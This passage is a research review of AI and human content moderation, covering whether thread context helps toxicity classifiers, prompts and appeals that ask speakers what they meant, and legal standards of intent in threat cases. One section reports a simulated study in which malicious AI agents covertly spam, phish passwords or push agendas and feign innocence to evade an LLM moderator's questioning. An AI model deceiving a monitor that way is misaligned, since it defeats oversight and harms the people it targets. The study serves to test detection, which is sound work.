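Most random comments are harmless, and hardly any parent comment could make "thanks for the link" toxic. Yu and colleagues started their collection from hate words, so nearly all their comments came from exchanges that might contain an attack. Xenos and colleagues found the same contrast within one collection. They trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, whether seeing the parent would change raters' votes. Of 250 comments it picked out, 40% depended on the parent, compared with 17% of 250 random ones. A platform could use a model like this to decide when a moderator needs to open the thread.

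A change that affects few comments overall can still affect most of the flagged ones. Yue and Vance report that the share of replies labeled toxic fell from 7.2% to 1.2%, using labels that Xenos and colleagues collected. About 95% of all labels stayed the same, but at least five in six of the replies labeled toxic lost that label.

Context probably doesn't explain that whole gap. The two sets of raters were different people, hired at different times, and Xenos and colleagues chose theirs for high accuracy on earlier tasks. Panel size matters too. If a comment counts as toxic when at least half its raters say so, a panel of four (the usual size in the original data) needs two votes and a panel of five needs three. If each rater had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, the panel of four would label it toxic 35% of the time and the panel of five only 16% of the time, even if context had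 no effect. A third group of new raters who judged the comments without the parent would have separated these effects, but the study didn't include one.

The drop on Twitter is more convincing in this respect than the 38.3% on Reddit because the same pool of workers did both rounds. On Reddit, different people judged the comments with and without the parent, so some labels would have changed merely because people disagree about hate speech.

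The studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. Seeing the parent comment made raters harsher on Wikipedia and more lenient on news sites and Twitter. Wikipedia's editors may hide more of their hostility behind polite wording, while tweets contain more swearing that a friendly thread can excuse. The Wikipedia result also appeared in a larger test, where raters called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of 10,000 different comments toxic with it. But the procedure may have contributed to the rise. In trials, raters who received several earlier comments tended to ignore them all, so Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed only the parent and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. That question made raters read the parent, but it could also have made them look harder for toxicity. Human moderators in a hurry may also skip long threads, as the raters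 in the trials did.

### Early classifiers and the parent comment

The first attempts to give classifiers the parent comment mostly failed. Pavlopoulos and colleagues built several context-aware classifiers with the 20,000 Wikipedia comments from their larger test, but none was clearly better than its context-free version. They also pasted the parent in front of the comment and sent both to Perspective. The chance that it scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one rose from 79% to 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

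Xenos and colleagues tried the same method on news comments. It reduced, but didn't remove, Perspective's extra errors on comments whose labels depended on the parent comment. So few comments depended on the parent that the method made no visible difference across all comments.

On Twitter the scores appeared to get much worse. The best classifier that Menini and colleagues trained had an F-score of 0.89 when it was trained and tested on labels that raters had given to isolated tweets. The best score was 0.77 when the classifier saw the thread and had to predict the labels raters gave in context. This doesn't show that context confused the classifier, because the labels had changed along with the input. The in-context labels were harder to predict, and the study doesn't report how well a classifier that saw only the tweet would have predicted them. The 0.89 is misleading because it measures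 how well a classifier reproduces judgments that raters often dropped when they saw the thread.

Yu and colleagues ran a fairer test by keeping the in-context labels fixed and varying only the input. Adding the parent comment raised the F-score from 0.58 to 0.61 overall and from 0.38 to 0.44 for counterspeech. Extra training data without the parent comment raised the overall score by the same amount. Adding the discussion's title didn't help.

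Later results are still mixed. *Context Matters* (2025) tested four classifiers on pairs of tweets and replies and reported substantial improvements from adding features of the parent tweet. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained models on 7,388 English and Danish pairs that raters had labelled in context. Their best model had an average F-score of 82% with the parent and 81.6% without it. One of its three tasks was to judge whether the reply agreed with the parent, which ought to be very hard without seeing the parent. The model may have relied on wording such as "exactly" or "you're wrong" and made little use of the parent. Raters also agreed only moderately on these labels, which limits how much any input can improve the score.

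### Language models that read more than the remark

A large language model can read a thread without special training, so it might be expected to do better, and some tests support this. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) gave four models a short description of the video or post under which each comment appeared. The share of toxic comments they found rose by 12 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1, for example, missed 708 toxic comments instead of 962. One comment that every model had missed was "Why did they elect a sick person?" All four flagged it when told that it was about a Serbian politician who had struggled through an interview. However, a description that made a model flag more comments of every kind, toxic or not, would also reduce the number missed, while producing more false positives.

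Adding context helped only a little on Reddit. The PluRule test pairs comments from the same discussion, one that breaks a rule of that community and one that doesn't. A system has to name the broken rule or say that there is none, so one that always approves scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% with the comment alone and 57.7% with the most helpful set of added context, according to published figures quoted in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026).

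Models also seem to use the parent comment differently from people. Yue and Vance compared how often replies to toxic and civil comments were labeled toxic. Raters who had not seen the parent were 2.5 times as likely to label a reply toxic when the parent was toxic as when it was civil. Among raters who had seen it, the ratio was 3.4. For Claude Haiku 5.5, seeing the parent lowered the ratio from 1.5 to 1.2, and it also fell for the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 27B. This fits with Haiku's larger error on long threads when it saw the parent.

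Suvarna and colleagues tested existing systems on posts to which GPT-4o had added a hostile or a harmless conversation. The systems agreed with members of the targeted group on 59.6% of the posts with a conversation, compared with 63.6% of all the test posts. The two figures are based on different posts and labels, so the conversations may not have caused the drop. But even with the conversation, the systems disagreed with group members on about 40% of the posts.

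### Community rules and earlier decisions

A remark can be acceptable in one forum and forbidden in another, whatever the speaker meant. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) introduced a dataset of 51,000 Reddit conversations labelled with the rule a comment broke. Its best model was given the community and the earlier conversation, and did nearly 50% better than models given neither. *CPL-NoViD* (2023) put the community's name, the text of its rule and the discussion into the prompt, and improved on the earlier results.

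Moderators also rely on their past decisions in similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla tested this kind of context with Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. Their experiments vary the written rules and the past decisions, but not whether the models see the conversation, so they can't show whether seeing it helps.

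Jev gave exactly the right answer for 52.7% of comments from PluRule's six largest communities when it received only the rules, and for 65.1% when it also received the five most similar earlier comments from the same community and the decisions on them. The improvement was smaller on PluRule's official test set, from 48.4% to 53.6%. Laya's results changed by less than two points in either direction.

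Nearly all of Jev's improvement came from finding more violations. In the six communities, it named the right rule for 62% of the rule-breaking comments, up from 37%, but it still wrongly flagged 32% of the acceptable ones. Past decisions show how a community applies its rules, which is useful even when the speaker's purpose is obvious, but they contain no information about what this speaker meant. They can also pass on old mistakes, as Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge. If moderators used to misread a dialect, their decisions would teach the system to misread it too.

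### Retrieved and invented context

A platform can retrieve the parent comment, which is a record of the exchange itself. It can also retrieve an encyclopaedia entry about a word in the remark, which is a record of facts about the world but not about the exchange. A language model can instead write the background itself. That background can contain real knowledge, such as what an abbreviation stands for, but the model has only the remark and its training to draw on, and these don't establish who the speaker was answering.

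Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for neutral background on each of about 21,000 tweets, without mentioning hate speech. Giving a small classifier this background along with each tweet raised its F-score from 0.72 to 0.75. Retrieved background was less reliable. Automatic lookup often finds an entry that has little to do with the post. ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts, raised the score to 0.74, but Wikipedia summaries lowered it to 0.70.

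With the generated background, the classifier made new errors in both directions. It misjudged 187 non-hateful tweets (4.4% of the test set, or about 7% of its non-hateful tweets) that it had judged correctly without the background. It also missed 158 hateful tweets (3.6% of the test set) that it had caught before. The higher F-score suggests that the background still corrected more verdicts than it spoiled. Some of the 345 new errors may be unrelated to context, since two separately trained classifiers will disagree on a few tweets anyway.

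The examples show how background can mislead the classifier. One tweet warns people what "becoming a groyper" does to their lives. Groypers are a far-right group, and the generated text described their ideology at length. The description was correct, but it led the classifier to mistake a warning against the group for hate speech. The classifier made the opposite error on short, openly hostile tweets such as "Fight me, communists", apparently because a long explanation made the whole text look descriptive.

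Background information generated by a model can also be false. In a second experiment with memes, one meme used a picture of Bill Cosby in a joke about drugging a woman's drink. Gemini misidentified the people in the image as a couple from the sitcom *Family Matters* and explained the meme as a warning about drinking too much. The classifier had recognised the meme as misogynous without this explanation, but failed to do so when the explanation was included.

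Brook and Markov got the best results when they kept the remark and the background separate. Having Gemini rewrite the tweet to include the background gave an F-score of 0.71, slightly worse than using no background. Moderators also have reason to keep the two apart, because an invented scene that reads like part of the record could easily be mistaken for evidence. An invented parent comment would be worse, because a moderator could decide the case based on words that nobody wrote.

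### The speaker's identity and history

Researchers have also used information about a remark's author as context. Menini and colleagues describe earlier work that looked for an aggressive attitude across a user's whole profile, and other work in which information about a user's network improved abuse detection. An older project that Brook and Markov review added usernames and article titles to a classifier, which raised its F-score by five points. Because the project added both together, the gain can't be credited to either one. The classifier may simply have learned which users usually write hateful comments.

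This information can help when the wording of a remark doesn't show its intent. The same slur can be an attack when an outsider uses it and a greeting when a member of the group does. If two people have traded friendly insults for years, a new insult between them is probably friendly too. But in the first case the platform has to infer group membership, as the model that guessed whether authors were LGBTQ did, and in the second it has to search past messages that people may have good reasons to keep private.

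A record of past conduct raises a different problem, because the system can end up judging the author instead of the remark. Dencker and colleagues mention research that classifies users, rather than texts, as hate speakers or counterspeakers. Yu and colleagues describe a German project that defined hate speech and counterspeech by the community the author belonged to. Such a definition may be adequate for studying how two movements interact, but it would be a poor rule for removing comments. All the tweets that Brook and Markov used came from accounts of known hate groups, yet raters judged about 62% of them non-hateful.

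A person's record of past flags may consist of mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.5% of one person's harmless comments and 1% of another's, perhaps because the second person writes in a dialect the system handles badly. If the errors are independent, the first person has a 39% chance of at least one false flag after 100 harmless comments, and the second has a 63% chance. A system that treats these flags as evidence of hostility will be more likely to flag the second person again, and each new flag will make the record look worse.

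A platform can limit these problems by using less context. Whether the two people have talked before and how the other person responded are more relevant to an ambiguous jibe than the author's full posting history, and checking them involves fewer people's messages. If a platform counts past violations, it could leave out automatic flags that no person has confirmed, and use the rest to decide the penalty after it has judged the remark.

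### Which context suits which remark

The parent comment helps most with short replies that don't say what they are about. Yu and colleagues examined the errors their classifier stopped making once it was given the parent. In 48% of them, the reply lacked information that the parent supplied. For example, "Found the short guy!" seems innocuous without the parent, in which a man of average height complains about tall people and their seats. Another 27% of the corrected errors involved negation, as when someone objects to sexism by saying they don't see it as a joke, and 19% involved sarcasm or irony.

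Showing the system the conversation also helps it recognize counterspeech, but less reliably. When Yu's best classifier was given the parent comment, its remaining mistakes most often involved negation (28%) and rhetorical questions (27%). Clearer instructions may help more than extra messages when the comment already expresses the speaker's disapproval, as most of the counterspeech that GPT-4 misjudged did.

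For crude talk between friends, the evidence that context helps comes from human raters. Menini and colleagues measured how closely the label "abusive" was associated with the presence of a swear word, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.77 when raters saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they saw them in their threads. In one thread, a person says that their next call will be to ask whether somebody is "fucking handling" an email or ignoring it, and another replies, "I'm fucking hanging up now", followed by "\*click\*". Raters who saw the thread could tell that the second person was playing along with the joke. Classifiers given the same threads found only about half of the tweets that were still abusive in context, so they had not learned the distinction well.

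To judge a comment on a public event, a system needs a description of the event, as the Balkan example shows. For an unfamiliar term it needs a reliable definition, and for a local rule it needs the text of the rule and perhaps some past decisions. Showing the parent comment is the wrong remedy when a model flags a harmless reply for containing the word "you", at least with the Claude models that Yue and Vance tested.

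Nearly all this research shows the system only what came before the remark. In ordinary conversation, the best evidence of how someone took a remark is their reply, and the best evidence that they misunderstood it is the speaker's correction after that. Suvarna and colleagues did include a follow-up comment, but GPT-4o wrote it. A platform that reviews comments after publication often has the real replies, and could test whether a "haha" from the person addressed helps a model recognise a joke.

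## Can a platform ask the speaker instead of guessing?

When the conversation around a remark doesn't show what the author meant, a platform can ask the author or the recipient. It can ask the author before the comment is posted, after it is flagged, or during an appeal. Platforms and researchers have tried all of these, mostly to reduce abuse or save moderators' time, so there is more evidence on how people behaved when asked than on how often their answers corrected a misreading.

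### Before the comment goes up

In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico randomly divided 219,052 Twitter users into two groups for a six-week trial. When people in one group tried to post an English reply that Twitter's classifier scored as likely harmful, a screen showed them their text and let them send, edit or delete it. The other group never saw the screen. The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies (5.80 per person compared with 6.20), and their total number of replies did not fall.

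People sent 69% of the prompted tweets as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised tweets, 37 had become less offensive and 3 more offensive. The other 60 were about as offensive as before, including 18 in which the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The researchers counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompt, so some of the measured fall in offensive replies may come from changed spelling. People also became less likely to edit or cancel each time they saw the prompt again.

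The prompt comes at the same point as Marcia's clarification of "ripped off", before anyone has replied. It also hints at how the writer's words may sound to others. But Marcia knew which ambiguity she was fixing, while the Twitter users learned only that their tweet might need a second look. Someone who then sent it unchanged could have been joking, quoting or deliberately insulting, and the click didn't record which. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Wang and colleagues propose prompts that ask about purpose, which would record the reason.

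Few of Twitter's prompts were mistakes, as judged by strangers. Before the trial, raters who could see the preceding tweet called 95% of a sample of eligible replies toxic. A classifier that over-flagged as much as Claude Haiku 5.5 did on news comments would mostly interrupt people who had written nothing wrong.

A prompt can also explain a local rule. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a 63-day randomised trial with 97,616 users of 33 Reddit communities, in which software checked drafts against rules that each community had set up. Successful contributions rose most in communities that had created many rules. Such prompts help people who don't know a rule, but not those whose meaning the software has misread.

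### Asking the person who received it

The dating app Tinder asks senders "Are You Sure?" when its software detects harmful language in a draft, and asks recipients "Does This Bother You?" when such a message arrives. Tinder (2021) said that the first question reduced inappropriate language by more than 10% in early testing, and that reports of inappropriate messages rose by 46% with the second. It gave no sample sizes and described no control group. It also did not report how many recipients said they were not bothered, which is important for judging intent.

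The recipient's answer is like an ordinary reply in conversation, except that it goes to the company. The sender may never see it, so they may not get the chance to correct a misunderstanding.

When a platform asks the recipient whether a remark bothers them, it is asking about the remark's effect rather than the sender's purpose. A harmless joke can bother someone, and a person who is afraid of the sender may say that a real threat is fine. On a public forum, the person addressed may laugh at a remark aimed at a third person, whom the platform doesn't ask.

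Tinder has since upgraded both questions with large language models and now automatically blurs messages that may be disrespectful, according to Mediaweek's *Tinder unveils biggest product overhaul in years at Sparks 2026 keynote* (2026). A recipient who first sees a message blurred knows that the software flagged it, which could influence their answer.

### Asking the author after a flag

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, had chatbots talk to Reddit users about their behaviour. They invited people whose comments had been removed through moderation in one of seven large communities and scored as toxic by Perspective. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot or a control group. In the first wave, the chatbot referred to the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many defended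 themselves, often complaining that the chatbot lacked the context to see why the comment wasn't toxic.

About 20% of people accepted an invitation to discuss the removed comment. Only 9% accepted a second version that mentioned their behaviour on Reddit in general, but 11% of those conversations involved some hostility, compared with 29% for the first version. People also reflected on their behaviour in 34% of them, up from 12%. Neither version measurably changed how toxic people were over the following month.

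The chatbots were meant to reform commenters, and replying to them could not get a comment restored. More people might reply if it could. A platform that asks commenters what they meant still has to decide what to do when they don't answer, and silence is weak evidence of guilt when most people ignore such messages.

A platform could also offer a specific reading, as Tony did with "Stolen", and ask, "Did you mean this as a threat to the person you replied to?" The author would then know which reading to reject, whereas a question about motive, such as "Why do you think you wrote that?", wouldn't reveal how anyone read the comment.

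Language models rarely ask clarifying questions unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguous questions but seldom request clarification. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that when models were asked to interpret ambiguous situations between people, they overwhelmingly settled on one reading.

Making a model ask every time isn't a good solution either. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared a model's usual behaviour with always asking for clarification, using simulated users. On one set of ambiguous questions, always asking reduced the average number of incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but increased repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 and lowered accuracy from 63% to 60%.

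No published trial appears to have had a language model ask people what a flagged remark meant and then used their answers to decide whether to remove it.

### Appeals with a stated reason

An appeal resembles third-position repair. Since 2023, Meta has let people add an explanation when they appeal. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* traces this option to a case about a meme in which a character with a Turkish flag for a face had two buttons to choose from, one for the claim that the Armenian genocide was a lie and the other for the claim that the Armenians had deserved it. Meta removed the meme as hate speech, but the Oversight Board overturned the decision. Most of its members thought the post condemned hatred or raised awareness of it.

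The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024) says that Meta received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals in February 2024, and that eight in ten of the people appealing used the option to add context. Of these, one in three chose "it was a joke" and one in five chose "to raise awareness". In nearly 1.9 million appeals that month, then, people said they had been joking. Meta says the option is available under any policy, so the total may include appeals over other kinds of removal. Neither source says how many explanations were true or how many posts Meta restored because of them.

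Choosing "it was a joke" from a menu is like Ava's "just kidding", which was enough for a friend who knew the background. A reviewer who doesn't know the background would need an explanation as well as the menu choice.

Many people give up when a platform asks them for more than a click. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023), in *AppealMod*, ran a four-month trial on r/pics, a Reddit community with 29 million users. They randomly assigned people appealing a ban either to the usual process or to one that first asked about their past behaviour and the community's rules. About 70% of the second group gave up, including 91% of those who had written toxic appeals. Moderators read far fewer appeals from this group but granted roughly as many as in the usual process. The questions therefore seem to have deterred mainly people whose appeals would have failed anyway, although some honest users may also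 have given up.

Moderators told the researchers they were more likely to grant an appeal if the user apologised or explained the circumstances, and less likely if the user didn't accept the mistake. This is sensible when someone has broken a rule and wants to come back, but a person whose joke the moderators misread has no mistake to accept, and saying so can look like defiance.

Meta offers another option with a similar drawback. After a first violation of certain rules, people can appeal or complete an educational exercise to avoid a strike. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), nearly three million people started the exercise over three months in early 2025, and more than 80% finished it. Someone Meta misread may find the exercise easier than an appeal, but then nobody discovers the error.

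### When a question is worth its cost

Asking the speaker takes time and annoys people, so a platform shouldn't do it for every flagged remark. Suppose removing a harmless remark does 4 units of harm, leaving up a violation does 1, and asking does 0.5. If p is the chance that the remark is a violation, the expected harm is 4 × (1 − p) for removing it and p for leaving it up.

| Chance of a violation | Remove | Leave | Ask | Cheapest |
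|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Leave |
| 70% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Remove |

With these values, asking has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between 50% and 87.5%. If the platform couldn't ask, it should leave a remark up when the probability is 80% or lower and remove it otherwise. The result depends heavily on the loss values, which are invented. If both kinds of mistake had a loss of 1 and asking had a loss of 0.5, asking would never be better than guessing.

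The rule assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the remarks given a 70% chance are violations. Perspective's scores didn't mean this, and a model's stated confidence may not either. If a platform relied on a model like MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which usually reported high confidence in its wrong verdicts, the platform would rarely ask speakers about the remarks the model had misread.

The table also assumes that the speaker's answer always shows whether the remark is a violation. Suppose that 100 remarks each have a 70% chance of being a violation, and that 70 of them are. The platform receives convincing explanations for 27 of the 30 harmless remarks, but also for 21 of the 70 violations. It leaves up those 48 remarks and removes the other 52. The 21 violations left up add a loss of 21, and the 3 harmless remarks removed add 12. The average loss is 0.33 per remark, or 0.83 including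 the loss from asking, compared with 0.70 for leaving everything up. Even with these fairly informative answers, asking would be worthwhile only if it added a loss of less than 0.37 per remark.

### What if abusers say they were joking?

Some people who meant harm will certainly claim they didn't. An explanation is evidence of harmless intent only if people who meant harm are less likely to give it. In the example, harmless authors were three times as likely as harmful ones to give a convincing explanation (90% against 30%), so a convincing explanation lowered the chance of a violation from 70% to 44%. Anyone can choose "it was a joke" from a menu, so that choice alone should barely change the estimate.

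In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested questioning on AI agents rather than people. The agents posted in simulated versions of communities from Moltbook, a social network for bots. Some took part honestly, while others secretly promoted a product, pushed a political agenda, tried to obtain passwords or spread spam.

The moderator, a small language model, first estimated an agent's purpose from its post. It then sent the agent up to three messages: a question about how it had written the post, a request for details that someone could check, and a confident claim about the agent's aim for the agent to correct. After each answer, the moderator calculated how likely an author with each possible purpose would be to write those words, and updated its estimate. It stopped early if the estimated probability that the agent was honest, or that it was malicious,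 reached 98%.

Questioning agents raised the combined score for spotting malicious ones and naming their purpose from 0.61 to 0.74. The gain was about twice as large for comments as for posts, which were longer and revealed more without questioning. The rate of wrong flags on honest agents rose from 6.6% to 9.1% in the communities used to tune the system, but fell from 12.2% to 7.0% in unfamiliar ones.

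The researchers then instructed the malicious agents to act harmless if a moderator questioned them. In the familiar communities, the system's detection rate rose from 67% to 71%, apparently because the sudden claims of innocence didn't resemble an honest member's answers. An LLM judge that read the answers to the same questions accepted such claims, and its detection rate fell from 64% to 53%.

These were small models playing scripted roles, and none was trying to pass off an insult as a joke. People may be much better at that. Still, the comparison suggests that a platform should ask a model whether a harmless author would be more likely than a hostile one to give an explanation, not just whether the explanation sounds innocent.

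The best explanations point to something that existed before the remark was flagged. "I was quoting the comment above" is easy to check. "We always talk like this" is harder, but earlier exchanges between the two people can support it. Asking for checkable details helped very little in the bot experiment, but the system scored only the wording of the answers and didn't verify them.

A friendly reply from the addressee is especially useful if it came before the flag, because the author had no penalty to escape yet. It still isn't proof, since the addressee may have laughed out of fear, and two people who enjoy tormenting a third can vouch for each other. Explanations may also become less useful as people learn which ones work. One Reddit moderator in the study by Atreja and colleagues worried that an automated process would encourage planned answers.

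### When the threat may be real

Waiting for an answer is riskier if someone may be about to commit violence. Suppose that missing a real threat counts as a loss of 20 instead of 1, and that leaving one up while waiting for an answer counts as a loss of 10. At a 30% chance that the threat is real, the expected loss is 6 for leaving the remark up, 2.8 for removing it, and 3.5 for asking (0.5 for the question and 3 for the delay). Removal is therefore the best choice, although leaving the remark up was best at the same probability in the table. The platform could also hide the remark while it asks, which would keep a harmless author's remark hidden for a few hours.

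Removing the words may do little to prevent violence, however, and other responses vary widely in how much harm they do. Hiding the Tennessee girl's message would have done her little harm, whereas the arrest did a great deal. A school counsellor could have questioned her and her friends that morning. Platforms have nobody like that to send, and they can take days to resolve even reports from people who know the local situation. Meta's Trusted Partners are charities, humanitarian agencies and researchers who alert it to emerging dangers. After the Oversight Board raised concerns in a case about gang violence in Haiti, the share of their cases that Meta resolved within five days rose from 69% in spring 2022 to 81% two years later, but almost a fifth still took longer.

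### Passing the case to a person

If the author's answer doesn't settle what the remark meant, the platform can refer it to a human reviewer. The reviewer needs the messages before and after the remark, the author's explanation and the interpretation that led to the flag.

There is little public evidence that reviewers at large platforms receive all this or have time to use it. The Oversight Board once recommended that Meta encourage moderators to investigate further or escalate the case when they weren't sure whether a meme was satirical. According to the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), Meta reported doing so but published nothing that would let anyone verify it.

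In an older case, a user shared an Al Jazeera news report and added only the word "ooh". According to Arab News, two reviewers found a violation, but Meta could not explain why and said it didn't require moderators to record their reasons. Without a recorded reason, later reviewers can't check the reasoning behind a decision.

Volunteer moderators on Reddit can investigate more freely. Some told Atreja and colleagues that they checked banned users' histories because sarcasm was hard to recognise, and that talking to users sometimes revealed the moderators' own mistakes. One said a user might have been banned because the moderator "simply did not get the joke".

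Constantin reports that Meta, by contrast, is giving AI more power over appeals as well as first decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that people must remain involved, because moderation requires deliberation about a community's values and AI can only look backward. The Oversight Board's *AI and Automation Paper September 2024* (2024) asks, more narrowly, that people who appeal be able to supply context that a human or AI moderator may have misinterpreted. An AI reviewer could use that context too, if the platform also gave it the thread.

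## Should a rule depend on what the speaker meant?

A commenter's explanation of what they meant matters only if the rule depends on their intent. "It was a joke" is a defense if the rule bans threatening someone on purpose, but not if it bans frightening someone. Many platform rules mention intent, and people disagree about whether they should.

People who think a rule should depend on intent say it is unfair to punish speakers for a meaning they never had in mind. The American Civil Liberties Union took this side in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about threats that the US Supreme Court decided in 2023. It welcomed the ruling that the government must prove that a defendant had a culpable state of mind, "and not merely that his words were objectively threatening". Howe explains in *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that Justice Elena Kagan,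 who wrote the majority opinion, thought a test based only on how observers read a statement would lead people to keep harmless remarks to themselves for fear of being misunderstood.

Others think a rule should depend on a message's effect, because a frightening message does harm whatever the sender meant. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in the same case, wrote that neither a threat's social value "nor its potential for 'injury' depends on the speaker's subjective intent". Intent is also hard to use in practice, because nobody can observe it at the scale of a platform. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* acknowledges that current systems can't reliably infer intent from short text, and notes that some moderation approaches go by observable harm instead.

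A rule based purely on effect works poorly when readers are unusually anxious or only claim to be hurt. According to the same paper, coordinated reports can also produce false positives. An effect-based rule could not distinguish a hundred users who reported a joke out of spite from a hundred people the joke had harmed.

A third option is to go by what a reasonable reader in that setting would understand, regardless of the speaker's private purpose or the reactions of unusual readers. Barrett, for example, would count a statement as a threat only if it would seem threatening to a reasonable listener who knows the "entire factual context".

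### A joke about blowing up an airport

In January 2010 Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old Englishman, was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport to meet a woman in Northern Ireland. When bad weather closed the airport, he tweeted that it had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!" In *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the High Court found no evidence that the tweet had alarmed any of his followers, who numbered about 600.

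Five days later, an off-duty security manager found the tweet while searching Twitter for the airport's name. His superior judged the threat not credible, partly because Chambers had used his own name and was about to fly from there. The airport police took no action but passed the tweet to South Yorkshire Police, who arrested Chambers at work. A magistrates' court convicted him of sending a message "of a menacing character", and the Crown Court upheld the conviction because it thought an ordinary person would find the tweet menacing.

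The High Court quashed the conviction because the tweet was not menacing, rather than because Chambers meant it as a joke. The judges held that a message lacks menace if the people who read it, or could reasonably be expected to, would brush it aside as a silly joke or empty banter. Chambers had sent the tweet to his followers rather than to the airport, under his own name, with a week's notice and two exclamation marks. The judges also gave weight to how people had reacted, especially the airport's managers, who showed no urgency even though they knew nothing of Chambers's earlier tweets.

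The judges said that the issue of Chambers's state of mind "does not arise for decision" and commented on it only briefly. They thought the prosecution would have needed to prove only that he recognised a risk of causing fear or apprehension in a reasonable member of the public, not that he wanted to frighten anyone. They added that someone who may have intended a joke, even a poor one in bad taste, is unlikely to have the guilty mind the offence requires. But a person can mean a joke and still realise that it may scare a stranger, and the judgment doesn't settle that case.

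The Crown Court had also treated menace as an objective question but reached the opposite conclusion about the same tweet. It took the managers' report to the police as a sign of alarm, whereas the High Court saw them as following a procedure. Under a reasonable-reader rule, a moderator doesn't have to guess what the speaker was thinking, but still has to decide what the reader knows and which reactions count.

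### Hundreds of messages to a singer

Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician he had never met. U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary* lists some that would look harmless on their own, such as "Good morning sweetheart". Others suggested he was watching her, and one told her to die. Whalen never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he created a new account. She came to believe he was threatening her life. She cancelled appearances, started carrying a gun and eventually left Colorado.

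A classifier that scored each message separately would have had little reason to flag the greeting, because without context its hostility would be hidden. Missing context led to the opposite error in Chambers's case, where it made a joke look like a crime.

A jury convicted Counterman of stalking, and he received a sentence of four and a half years. The Colorado courts had considered only whether a reasonable person would take his messages as threats. The Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that the state must also show at least recklessness, which for threats means that the speaker knew others could regard the statements as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

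The Court set aside the judgment against Counterman and sent the case back to Colorado, but it did not find that his messages were harmless or that he had not been reckless. It also did not require proof that a speaker meant to threaten, since recklessness was enough. The U.S. Courts summary calls the requirement "subjective intent to threaten" shown by recklessness, which is easy to misread because a reckless speaker need not want to frighten anybody.

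| | *Chambers* | *Counterman* |
|---|---|---|
| Would readers take it as a threat? | No, so the conviction fell | Colorado's courts thought so, and the Supreme Court did not decide |
| What must the speaker have had in mind? | Not decided, but the judges thought awareness of the risk would do | At least awareness of the risk |
| Must the speaker have wanted to cause fear? | No, in the judges' view | No |

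Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought recklessness was too low a bar for prosecuting "heated words". The majority answered that a higher bar would bring only "diminishing returns for protected expression" while making real threats harder to counter (quoted in publicdefenders.us, *Counterman v. Colorado*). Lawyers still disagree about what the ruling will change in practice, according to Smolla (2023).

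The two cases suggest a rule between the extremes. Knowing that a post is likely to frighten people can be enough to blame its author, even if the author also thought it was funny. Both cases concerned criminal convictions, though, so they don't establish when a platform may hide a comment.

### Speakers who want to be ambiguous

Some people word a remark so that they can later claim they meant something innocent. Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee analysed this tactic in *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (2008), using the example of a driver who hints to a police officer that they could settle a ticket on the spot. A corrupt officer would take the money, while an honest one would understand the hint but struggle to prove that it was a bribe. A moderation rule that spares every ambiguous remark gives hostile commenters the same reason to hint.

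Dog whistles are phrases that carry a message for part of an audience while the rest hear nothing unusual. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), points out that people can pass them on unwittingly. Someone who does this has no hostile purpose, but the phrase may still affect the audience as it did before. A platform that punishes the repetition correctly recognizes this effect but attributes to the speaker an intent they didn't have.

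The recklessness standard weakens the "only joking" defence because it covers a joker who knew how the target would take the remark. It helps less with coded remarks, where someone has to show that the speaker knew the hostile meaning.

An American prosecution now depends on that question. In May 2025 James Comey, a former FBI director whom Donald Trump had fired, posted an Instagram photo of seashells arranged as "86 47". Trump is the 47th president. Fortune's *James Comey indicted over posting allegedly threatening photo of seashells* (2026) notes that Merriam-Webster defines "86" as slang for getting rid of something, and leaves out the newer sense "to kill" because it is rare. Trump said the number meant assassination and that a child would know it. According to Reason's *Records show the government illegally surveilled James Comey* (2026), Comey deleted the post within hours and wrote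 that he had assumed the shells were a political message and hadn't realised that some people associated the numbers with violence.

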